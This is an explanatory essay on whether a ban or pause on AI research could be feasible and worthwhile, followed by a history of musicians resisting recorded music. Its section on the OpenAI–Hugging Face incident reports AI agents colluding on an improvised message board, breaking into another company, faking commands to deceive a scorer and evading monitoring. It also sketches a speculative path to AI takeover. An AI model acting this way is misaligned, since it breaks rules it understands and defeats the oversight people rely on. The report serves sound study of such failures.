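# Would a Ban on AI Research Be Feasible? Arguments, Enforcement and the Record of Past Bans

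## What would a ban on AI research forbid?

A ban on AI research would be a law, or an agreement between states, that prohibits some of the work of making artificial intelligence (AI) more capable and has no end date. Proposals to restrict AI have multiplied since 2023, and both supporters and opponents use "ban", "pause" and "slowdown" loosely. A pause is a halt meant to end after a set time or once certain conditions are met. Pacing means slowing AI's improvement without halting development. Very few campaigners for these measures want to forbid all AI research, and most of the proposals would leave today's chatbots and other AI services running. The choice of what to forbid affects how easily a rule could be enforced, because some parts of AI development are much easier to observe than others.

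### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes computing power ("compute"), data, algorithms and skilled people. The compute comes from thousands of specialised chips running together in data centres. The data are mostly huge collections of text, code and images, and the algorithms are the methods by which a computer learns from them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most advanced research.

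During training, developers feed examples to a neural network, a mathematical function with hundreds of billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts, for example, the next word of a passage, and software measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Repeated over a vast number of passages, these corrections produce a model that can write, translate or program, though no engineer wrote rules for those tasks. Developers then refine the model for particular kinds of work in a phase called post-training. Recent gains come increasingly from this phase, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific assessment. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The law blog Inside Privacy, summarising the same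 assessment, puts the largest runs of 2025 at probably more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and a single answer needs a tiny fraction of the compute that training took. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, copy and run. A later ban on training would not stop people from running the copies already in circulation. Scher and colleagues conclude that governments would have to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would need to police inference as well, which would require more invasive controls.

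The training run that produces a released model is only a small part of the work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that about a tenth of it went into these final runs. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, artificial training data and basic research. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, by Epoch AI's count, though the $50 billion presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

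Research money pays partly for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that give the same capability for less compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A government that wanted to stop AI from improving would therefore have to deal with both very large computations and the ideas that make smaller ones sufficient.

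### From an open letter to a draft treaty

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, brought the idea of stopping to a wide public. Published on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, it called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

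The laboratories carried on. Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that he had not expected the letter to stop them, because competition had locked executives into a "race to the bottom". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), has since objected to the 2023 proposal on the grounds that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He thinks the models of that period were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so researchers could have learnt little from them about controlling stronger ones.

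The institute's next major appeal dropped the time limit. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates it to 22 October 2025. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) reproduces the full wording, under which the prohibition would be lifted only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and most of the public firmly supported going ahead. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. By 2026, more than 134,000 people had signed.

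Both conditions are necessary, but meeting them would not oblige anyone to lift the prohibition. The statement also does not specify who would judge scientific consensus or how public buy-in would be measured. Its signatories disagree about whether it calls for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as a call for a global ban and contrasts it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. A prohibition with no end date is a ban as defined above, but Russell is partly right, because a developer who satisfied both scientists and the public could in principle go ahead.

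In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops large training runs and a narrow range of research, while existing models keep running. The restrictions would stay until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. The draft's possible conditions for lifting them include strong controls on misuse and a years-long record of solving problems in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend).

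In 2026 people inside the AI companies took up the argument. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the company to pause its model training. AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). On 12 September the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). A slower pace is far short of a halt, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still calls stopping or pausing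 AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The range of proposals

Pacing is the mildest proposal and the vaguest. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what it means or how to implement it. Amodei's version would let training and technical progress continue but require companies to take enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm it. He suggests, for example, a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company may use a significantly stronger model to help build the next one. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have auditors verify how each company divides its compute and would then shift chips from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. The think tank IFP prefers an if-then rule, which would change nothing until automated AI research crosses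 a risk threshold. Incentives would then move compute and talent from the risky activities to uses such as new applications.

These measures would slow AI progress by very different amounts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Delaying a pretraining run (the first phase of training) by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. Larsen and Dean expect a 15% cap on capabilities work starting in January 2027 to cause about a year's delay. These numbers deserve some caution because they are rough and because all three forecasters belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants stronger measures than Amodei does. But Epoch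 AI's breakdown of OpenAI's budget also suggests that delaying one run would have little effect, since most of the research would continue.

A timed pause goes further, because it stops improvement altogether for a while. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a version that would be relatively simple to enforce. The government would require companies to use all their compute for inference, so customers would keep their service and no chips would be left for building better models. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then use the time to seek an international deal.

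A cap on training compute forbids any training run above a fixed number of FLOP. Compute is convenient to limit because inspectors can count chips and because the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for how powerful the model is, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Scher and colleagues set their cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the compute used in the largest runs of 2025. A cap alone becomes less effective as training methods improve. If they keep improving threefold a year, then after four years a run just under the cap would match one that had needed 81 times as much compute at the start.

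A ban on superintelligence forbids an outcome, which is harder to write into law. Definitions of superintelligence differ. Hardin's covers AI that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks, whereas Scher and colleagues mean AI substantially smarter than humans at *all* of them. Nobody knows what scale of training would produce it, either. An inspector cannot look for a system that does not yet exist, so a legislature would have to write the ban as limits on things an inspector can see.

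The draft treaty therefore includes a ban on capabilities research. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but accept it because limiting compute alone would let AI improve through better algorithms. They would forbid work that leads towards superintelligence or would undermine verification, and exempt application-specific AI such as self-driving cars. That line is difficult to draw. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to do so for the milder purpose of pacing and concluded that no definition could track exactly which activities improve capabilities. They chose to err on the side of counting too much, and they note that the simplest definition meeting all their requirements would count everything an AI company does. Anyone drafting a ban would have similar reasons to define the forbidden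 research broadly.

A ban on all AI research, finally, would cover university courses and spam filters, and none of the main campaigns wants one. The Future of Life Institute's staff said in 2023 that the pause they proposed did not imply such a ban. Even *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), would allow existing chatbots, self-driving cars and medical AI under adequate oversight. The main dispute is over narrower proposals, especially whether a halt to frontier development could work.

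### What "feasible" means

A restriction on AI is feasible only if it meets four conditions: governments could enact it, they could enforce it, it would achieve its purpose, and they could sustain it without unacceptable sacrifices. People who disagree about feasibility are often thinking of different conditions.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to enact their treaty does not exist yet, and they suggest working towards it in stages, starting with transparency measures. Inspections, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers may expose a secret project, but they cannot stop a state that breaks the rules openly. The treaty therefore also provides for sanctions and, if those fail, for disrupting the project by other means.

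Whether a restriction succeeds depends on how much time its supporters think they need. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it on alignment. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. A law that delayed superintelligence by eighteen months would therefore satisfy Amodei but not Lifland, even if every company obeyed it.

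Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own plan has drawbacks. It would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, impose losses on industry and financial markets, risk leaking sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. These drawbacks could also grow over time. If algorithms kept improving, inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, until ordinary consumer computers became a concern. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is another reason they want to restrict research.

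A ban can have some effect without perfect enforcement. Most researchers want to publish, build a reputation and do work that the people around them consider decent, and a law against their research would make all of that harder even if it were rarely enforced. A company could no longer openly raise billions of dollars, order chips or sell the result. Epoch AI points out that if most of the spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what works from the leaders can replicate their results for a fraction of the original cost. If the leaders stopped, anyone who continued in secret would probably have to pay for the exploration themselves.

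These pressures most affect people who care about the law and need the open market. They would have much less effect on a government that funds its own secret laboratory, and Scher and colleagues warn that if only cautious actors stop, others will continue towards superintelligence. A ban that some actors evade might therefore slow the field considerably and allow more time for safety work, but still fail to prevent superintelligence, because one successful project would be enough to create it.

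## What are the arguments for and against stopping AI development?

A ban that every country obeyed could still be a mistake if the benefits it delayed outweighed the harm it prevented. People who roughly agree about the size of the danger disagree about whether a ban would be worth it. Dario Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, and he opposes a halt. Scher and colleagues, who report that estimate, think even a 10% chance of extinction is enough to require one.

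### The risk of extinction

Most of the dangers that Scher and colleagues list come from people using AI as a tool, for example to make biological weapons or run a police state. They think humanity would probably survive those. They mainly fear an AI system capable enough to take power from humans permanently. It might kill people deliberately, perhaps to stop them from building a competing AI, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal incompatible with human survival.

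Supporters of stopping AI development cite estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that he saw a 20% probability of a catastrophic outcome. In a survey of researchers at leading AI conferences that year, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks.

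These figures are judgements, since there is no record of earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. Most survey respondents gave a figure below 10%, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. Critics who see fear of AI as another panic about new technology would discount the numbers further. But the people giving them include some of those who know the technology best, so a government would need a good reason to treat the risk as negligible.

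The argument for stopping AI development does not require extinction to be likely. An expected loss is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Scher and colleagues call that chance unacceptable and compare it with the risks in the nuclear industry, where societies take stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

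There are two good replies. The first, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped draw attention to extinction risk, is that people also die without superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The second is that developers can change the probability. Amodei rejects the description of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" because the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. On this view, a 10% risk is a reason to build AI differently. Whether that works depends on how well companies control the systems they already have, and an incident in 2026 provided some evidence about this.

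### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves) escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a string that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

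OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. On 8 July one of them left a request for help in Artifactory, a store of software packages that all the agents could reach, and others found it. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from the safety group Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

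By then the agents already knew how to generate the flag for any task, having worked it out within hours, but they expected the scoring software to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their results. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in to help the group. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt so that the group would learn something. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. A few agents refused to take part.

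The incident, which OpenAI calls a "warning shot", is good evidence for part of the case for stopping. Current training methods produced agents that pursued an unintended goal for days, cooperated on a large scale and broke rules they understood. OpenAI, a leading company, also failed to notice in time. One of its teams had seen message-board activity in late May, but the alert that exposed the agents came on 19 July, about a week after the break-in.

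Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", measured from the cheating known six months earlier. Cotra thinks that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring until they controlled its research.

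Those later steps are conjecture, and Cotra presents them as a personal view. The agents were trying to pass a test. Wherever METR saw them reasoning about falsifying transcripts, the aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI had also run the test without the safeguards it applies to its products. In a later OpenAI experiment, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make the models over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The company also says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. These are OpenAI's own findings, because METR's agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

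The transcripts were also so long that METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and about 5% of the agents involved were copies of that model. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

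People have drawn different policy conclusions from the incident. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), and in September he used the incident to argue for slowing down. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti goes further, arguing that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. The incident seems to support a slowdown more directly than an indefinite ban, because OpenAI identified remedies within weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on hold while it tested them. But most of those remedies were available beforehand, and OpenAI applied them only after a break-in at another company.

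### Would more time make AI safer?

Supporters of a halt want time for alignment research. Scher and colleagues argue that the problem is hard because developers do not write a model's goals. Nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or adjust its weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. Developers have not solved much easier problems either. Users can still trick leading models into producing forbidden answers, and models cheat on tasks and lie despite their makers' efforts to prevent it.

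Some researchers are more optimistic. segyges's *Against Doom and Pause AI* quotes one who has come to think that aligning current agents based on language models is "actually fairly straightforward" and that ordinary research has a good chance of managing it within ten years. This view is compatible with much of the case for a halt, because it concerns current agents and superintelligence might arrive in less than ten years.

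A stronger objection is that safety researchers need powerful models to study. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 for this reason. He says that slowing down to work on aligning the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Bostrom builds the same idea into a model of when to launch superintelligence. In this model, safety research makes moderate progress before the system exists. Once researchers have the system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research, so the risk falls very fast for some weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year. After that, the easy problems have been solved and the risk falls more slowly. For many of the parameter values he tries, the best strategy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. In some scenarios,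 it also helps to speed up the earlier stage.

Amodei accepts that his version of the objection is now much weaker. He describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and researchers could still study them during a halt to training. Bostrom's version still applies, because today's models may not have the problems that matter most. Scher and colleagues themselves expect far harder alignment problems to appear only at capability levels where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, researchers would have to use a long halt to gain a deeper understanding of how such systems work, and experiments on existing models might not be enough for that.

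But the same expectation makes Bostrom's plan dangerous, because the plan requires a company to contain a superintelligent system while studying it. Far weaker agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI had put them in an environment built to isolate them.

### Jobs, misuse and concentrated power

A halt could also appeal to people who doubt that AI will ever escape human control. Scher and colleagues note that it would limit mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability. If models stopped improving, employers could automate only what existing systems can do, terrorists would not get more capable AI systems to help them, and no government or company could use a sudden lead in AI to dominate everyone else.

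Opponents of a halt reply that narrower measures could deal with these harms with fewer drawbacks. Amodei argues that whether someone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards, and that well-built AI is among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A halt would also stop work on those defences, while existing models remained in circulation. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, reducing democratic oversight and increasing the risk of concentrated power. Supporters who fear different harms would also disagree about when to end a halt. Proof that a superintelligence was safe would satisfy people worried about extinction but not those who expected to lose their jobs to it.

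### The benefits that a halt would delay

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years and greatly accelerate economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Even if curing most major diseases took 20 years, a long halt would mean that many people died of conditions AI could have helped to cure.

Bostrom tries to calculate how much risk this would justify. About 170,000 people die every day. He assumes that the average person alive now has 40 years left, and that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence immediately carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

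(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If successful superintelligence added only 20 years, giving 60 instead of 40, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%.

That first calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for waiting while safety improves, he finds that the best delay is usually a few years or less, unless the initial risk is very high and safety work is slow. The old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy, since they are less likely to survive the wait.

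In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds this reasoning reckless, objecting that it counts only people alive today and ignores what they want. He argues that most people would refuse a gamble with a substantial chance of killing everyone, however long a life it offered them. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a step. Bostrom replied in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that counting only existing people is one component of a more plausible view, not the view he would endorse all things considered. His paper also disclaims support for any particular policy.

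The benefits lost to a halt also depend on what it forbids. Under the draft treaty, some medical research with AI could continue. The case against waiting is weaker if less of the expected progress needs superintelligence, but nobody knows how much does.

### Amodei's case against a halt

In November 2026 Amodei called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

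The first reason is mainly an objection to stopping alone. If democratic countries halted development and others did not, the most powerful technology in the world could end up with governments that use it for repression. The draft treaty would avoid this by including China from the start. Scher and colleagues also think that a superintelligence nobody can control would be a disaster whoever built it. Winning the race therefore helps only if the winner can solve alignment in time.

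Amodei seems to accept part of this. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported on 7 December that Amodei would support a pause if it included a verifiable global freeze with China. A global freeze would delay medical cures as much as a national one, which suggests that he is more concerned about rivalry than about the lost benefits. His willingness to consider a freeze also shifts much of the disagreement from whether a halt is desirable to whether governments could verify one.

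Amodei believes AI can be built safely partly because of what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. This may well improve standards, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can control a superintelligence. Amodei also acknowledges that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, have happened at Anthropic.

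Haggstrom makes a related complaint about an earlier essay in which Amodei dismissed the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power. Amodei's reason was that tidy predictions about AI often turn out wrong. Haggstrom replies that Amodei should explain concretely why this prediction would fail in a way that benefits humanity.

### Government power and the end of a pause

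Some opponents of a pause fear how it would be enforced more than the delay itself. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay from a 2023 debate among people worried about AI risk, argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. Bostrom lists a more totalitarian future among the possible side effects, along with a brief moratorium becoming a permanent ban.

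Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of the online companion to their book. They argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Their proposal would also forbid governments themselves from building superintelligence. Since frontier development currently needs huge numbers of specialised chips, they think controls need not intrude on ordinary life any more than nuclear controls do. This is a fairly strong reply for a ban that starts soon. It gets weaker if chips and algorithms improve enough for people to do dangerous work on a laptop, which Yudkowsky and Soares say might happen within ten years.

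A related worry is that AI could advance abruptly when a pause ends. If a government stops large training runs but allows chip production and research on methods to continue, developers will build up an "overhang" of unused capability. Suppose methods keep improving threefold a year, the trend Scher and colleagues cite, and the stock of chips quadruples during a three-year pause. A developer who then used the whole stock could train with the equivalent of 108 times as much compute as before the pause (3 × 3 × 3 × 4). *We're Not Ready*, another contribution to the 2023 debate, warns that lifting such a partial pause could bring extraordinarily fast progress and a more intense international race. Bostrom adds that society would have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems along the way.

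Supporters of a ban reply that governments should also stop improvements in chips and algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares want this, and the draft treaty would restrict research and monitor chips. These measures would shrink the overhang but would require a broader ban, which strengthens the objection about government power. A government could also raise the limit on training gradually at the end of a pause, so that developers could not use the whole overhang at once.

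### A worked example

People can accept most of the same facts and still disagree, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose humanity can either build superintelligence now or halt for ten years first, and that superintelligence, if all goes well, immediately ends deaths from all other causes. This assumption strongly favours building it now. At 170,000 deaths a day, the delay would then mean about 620 million more deaths.

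Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without the delay, *q* the probability after it, and *L* the number of lives that a catastrophe would cost. Building now causes *p* × *L* expected deaths. Waiting causes 620 million + *q* × *L*. The halt is therefore better when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > 620 million.

| Assumptions | *p* | *q* | *L* | Expected deaths, build now | Expected deaths, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
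| Starting case | 10% | 5% | 8 billion | 800 million | 1,020 million |
| Higher risk | 20% | 10% | 8 billion | 1,600 million | 1,420 million |
| Delay reduces risk more | 10% | 1% | 8 billion | 800 million | 700 million |
| 16 billion future people also count | 10% | 5% | 24 billion | 2,400 million | 1,820 million |

In the starting case, halving a 10% risk does not justify a ten-year delay. Each of the three changes makes the delay worthwhile. If only people alive today count, the delay has to reduce the risk by almost eight percentage points to be worthwhile.

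The result also depends on the assumption about medicine. If superintelligence would give the people who die during the delay only ten more years each, waiting would lose 6.2 billion years of life. Reducing the risk from 10% to 5% would save 16 billion years, assuming each person alive has 40 years left, so waiting is better even in the starting case.

Future lives can easily dominate the calculation. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* works through an estimate in which the destruction of the Earth would mean the loss of about 10¹⁷ lives, nearly all of them in the future. With that figure, a ten-year halt is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about six in a billion. The paper also questions who would bear the loss if future people never exist. It favours basing policy on the majority view, which may differ from any one person's answer.

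Delaying AI could also endanger future people, because AI is not the only threat to them. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay gives researchers more time for alignment but leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered pathogens, that a safe superintelligence could reduce. If those dangers carried a 0.5% chance of extinction each year, waiting ten years would add nearly five percentage points of risk and cancel almost all of the gain in the starting case. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* similarly finds that humanity could rationally accept an AI risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more.

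The halt might also increase the danger from AI itself, for example if it ended in a sudden jump in capabilities or shifted development to less careful developers. Then *q* would be larger than *p*, and the more weight future people were given, the worse the halt would look.

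## What happened when musicians tried to stop recorded music?

Musicians' resistance to recorded music had mixed results. American composers won a right to payment in 1909. Theatre musicians lost most of their jobs to sound film around 1930, despite an expensive publicity campaign. In 1942 their union stopped its members from making records, and it held out until the record companies agreed to pay into a fund for live music. According to TechRadar's *I'm old enough to remember when musicians wanted to ban synths* (2026), supporters of generative AI dismiss musicians' objections to it as a repeat of earlier backlashes against new musical tools. That comparison implies that resistance is pointless, which the history of recorded music only partly supports.

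### Sousa and the copyright law of 1909

John Philip Sousa, the bandleader who composed "The Stars and Stripes Forever", predicted in *The Menace of Mechanical Music* (1906) that phonographs and player pianos (pianos that play themselves from perforated paper rolls) would damage musical culture. He expected that children who could hear music at home without effort would stop practising, amateur players would gradually disappear, and music teachers would lose their work. He also thought that machine music had no soul, and he worried that people's throats would weaken and their chests would shrink once they stopped singing.

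Sousa also complained that a manufacturer could buy one copy of a march, turn it into thousands of rolls or records and owe the composer nothing. He called this the "immediate occasion" of his article, because Congress was considering a bill that would give composers control over mechanical copies of their music.

The two complaints were closely connected. *John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"* (Warfield, 2009) describes the essay as part of a campaign for the bill and points out that Sousa's income depended on amateurs, who bought his sheet music and then tickets to his concerts. Critics at the time noticed that he predicted the end of amateur music but asked Congress only for royalties, which would leave the phonograph in every home. They also called him a hypocrite, since his own band had released several hundred recordings by 1905. Sousa replied that he took no personal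 part in the recording sessions. In 1923, with royalties secure, he praised Thomas Edison's talking machine for promoting good taste in music and did not mention amateurs. Warfield allows that Sousa's worry about amateurs may have been sincere, but payment seems to have mattered more to him.

The courts did not help composers. In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company*, a case about two popular songs, Day (1908) wrote for the US Supreme Court that a piano roll was not a copy of the sheet music. A copy had to be a written or printed record in notation that a person could read, and even the people who made piano rolls could not normally read them as music. Day accepted that manufacturers might be profiting from music they had not paid for, but left that problem to Congress.

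A year later, U.S. Congress' *An Act To amend and consolidate the Acts respecting copyright* (1909) dealt with this by giving composers control over mechanical reproduction of their new works, subject to a compulsory licence. Composers could refuse to let anyone record a piece, but once they had let one company record it, any other company could do so too by paying two cents for each roll or disc it made.

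Congress limited composers' control partly because it feared a monopoly. The Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960) explains that the Aeolian Company, a maker of piano rolls, had signed exclusive long-term agreements with many music publishers. In return, Aeolian took the White-Smith case to the Supreme Court. If composers and publishers had gained an unlimited right, Aeolian might have controlled most of the market. The two-cent rate lasted until the end of 1977, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Mechanical License Royalty Rates*.

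The 1909 law therefore made recording slightly more expensive but guaranteed manufacturers access to the music. It did nothing for the performers on the records. Federal copyright did not protect sound recordings until 1972, as *AI and the Sound of Music* (2024) explains, so performers who wanted a share of the profits had to get it some other way.

### Sound film and the campaign against "canned music"

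Musicians lost few jobs to recording at first. Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, a history of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), argues that early records increased demand for live performance by teaching more people to appreciate music. Silent films helped musicians even more because they needed live accompaniment. By 1926 theatres employed 22,000 players, and Leiter credits the film industry with a tenfold increase.

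In 1926 Warner Brothers introduced the Vitaphone, which synchronised a disc with the picture. An orchestra of 15 cost a theatre about $46,800 a year in wages. Sound equipment for a large house cost at most $15,000, so it could pay for itself in about four months, leaving aside running costs. *The Birth of the Talkies* quotes an official estimate from 1931 that 9,885 musicians, about half of those working in theatres, had lost their jobs within two years. In New York City the number working in theatres fell from 3,200 in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931. The Depression made other work hard to find, and the film studios created only about 200 new jobs, all for the best players. Theatre employment never recovered, and in 1950 about 4,100 musicians worked in American theatres of every kind.

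Some AFM members, especially in St. Louis, wanted to stop recording for films so that studios would have no soundtracks. The union's president, Joseph Weber, refused. He thought no union could block a new technology permanently, and he expected the studios to lure good players out of the union with guaranteed salaries. Local branches went on strike in Des Moines, Omaha, Seattle, Chicago and elsewhere, but according to the history of Local 802 AFM, the union's New York branch, the strikes did not stop the layoffs. A San Francisco lawsuit to make theatres with sound equipment keep an organist or orchestra also failed.

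Weber tried to change public opinion instead. From late 1929 the union advertised against "canned music" in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines. Time's *Weber v. Robots* describes one advertisement that showed a robot plucking a harp beside a weeping muse and a howling dog. In 1930 the union founded the Music Defense League, and more than three million people sent in coupons opposing the removal of live music from theatres. Leiter puts the campaign's cost at nearly a million dollars over two years.

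Even this campaign did not call for a ban. Exhibitors Herald World (1929), a trade paper for cinema owners, remarked that the advertisements did not absolutely oppose canned music. Leiter thinks that the League slowed the loss of jobs a little. But signing a coupon took little effort, and audiences kept buying tickets. In July 1929 an executive at the Fox studio said that cinemas were doing 30% more business than the year before. By 1931 Weber admitted that the union could no longer strike successfully, because a theatre with sound equipment could open without musicians.

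### How Petrillo gained control of the players

James Petrillo, who led the union's Chicago branch, saw that record companies still needed musicians even if theatres did not. Most workers who lose their jobs to a machine don't help build it, but he argued that musicians were making the product that replaced them and so had a right to refuse to record.

Petrillo tested this idea in February 1937 by forbidding Chicago members to record without special permission. The ban lasted 18 months and cost them about $250,000 in wages. He had recognised from the start that companies might record in other cities. The threat of a national ban and a radio strike achieved more. Radio networks and their affiliates, which had been spending $3.5 million a year on musicians, agreed to spend another $2 million. The Department of Justice then advised that such agreements were illegal, and they lapsed in 1940.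 That year a federal appeals court ruled that musicians could not stop a radio station from broadcasting a record once someone had bought it.

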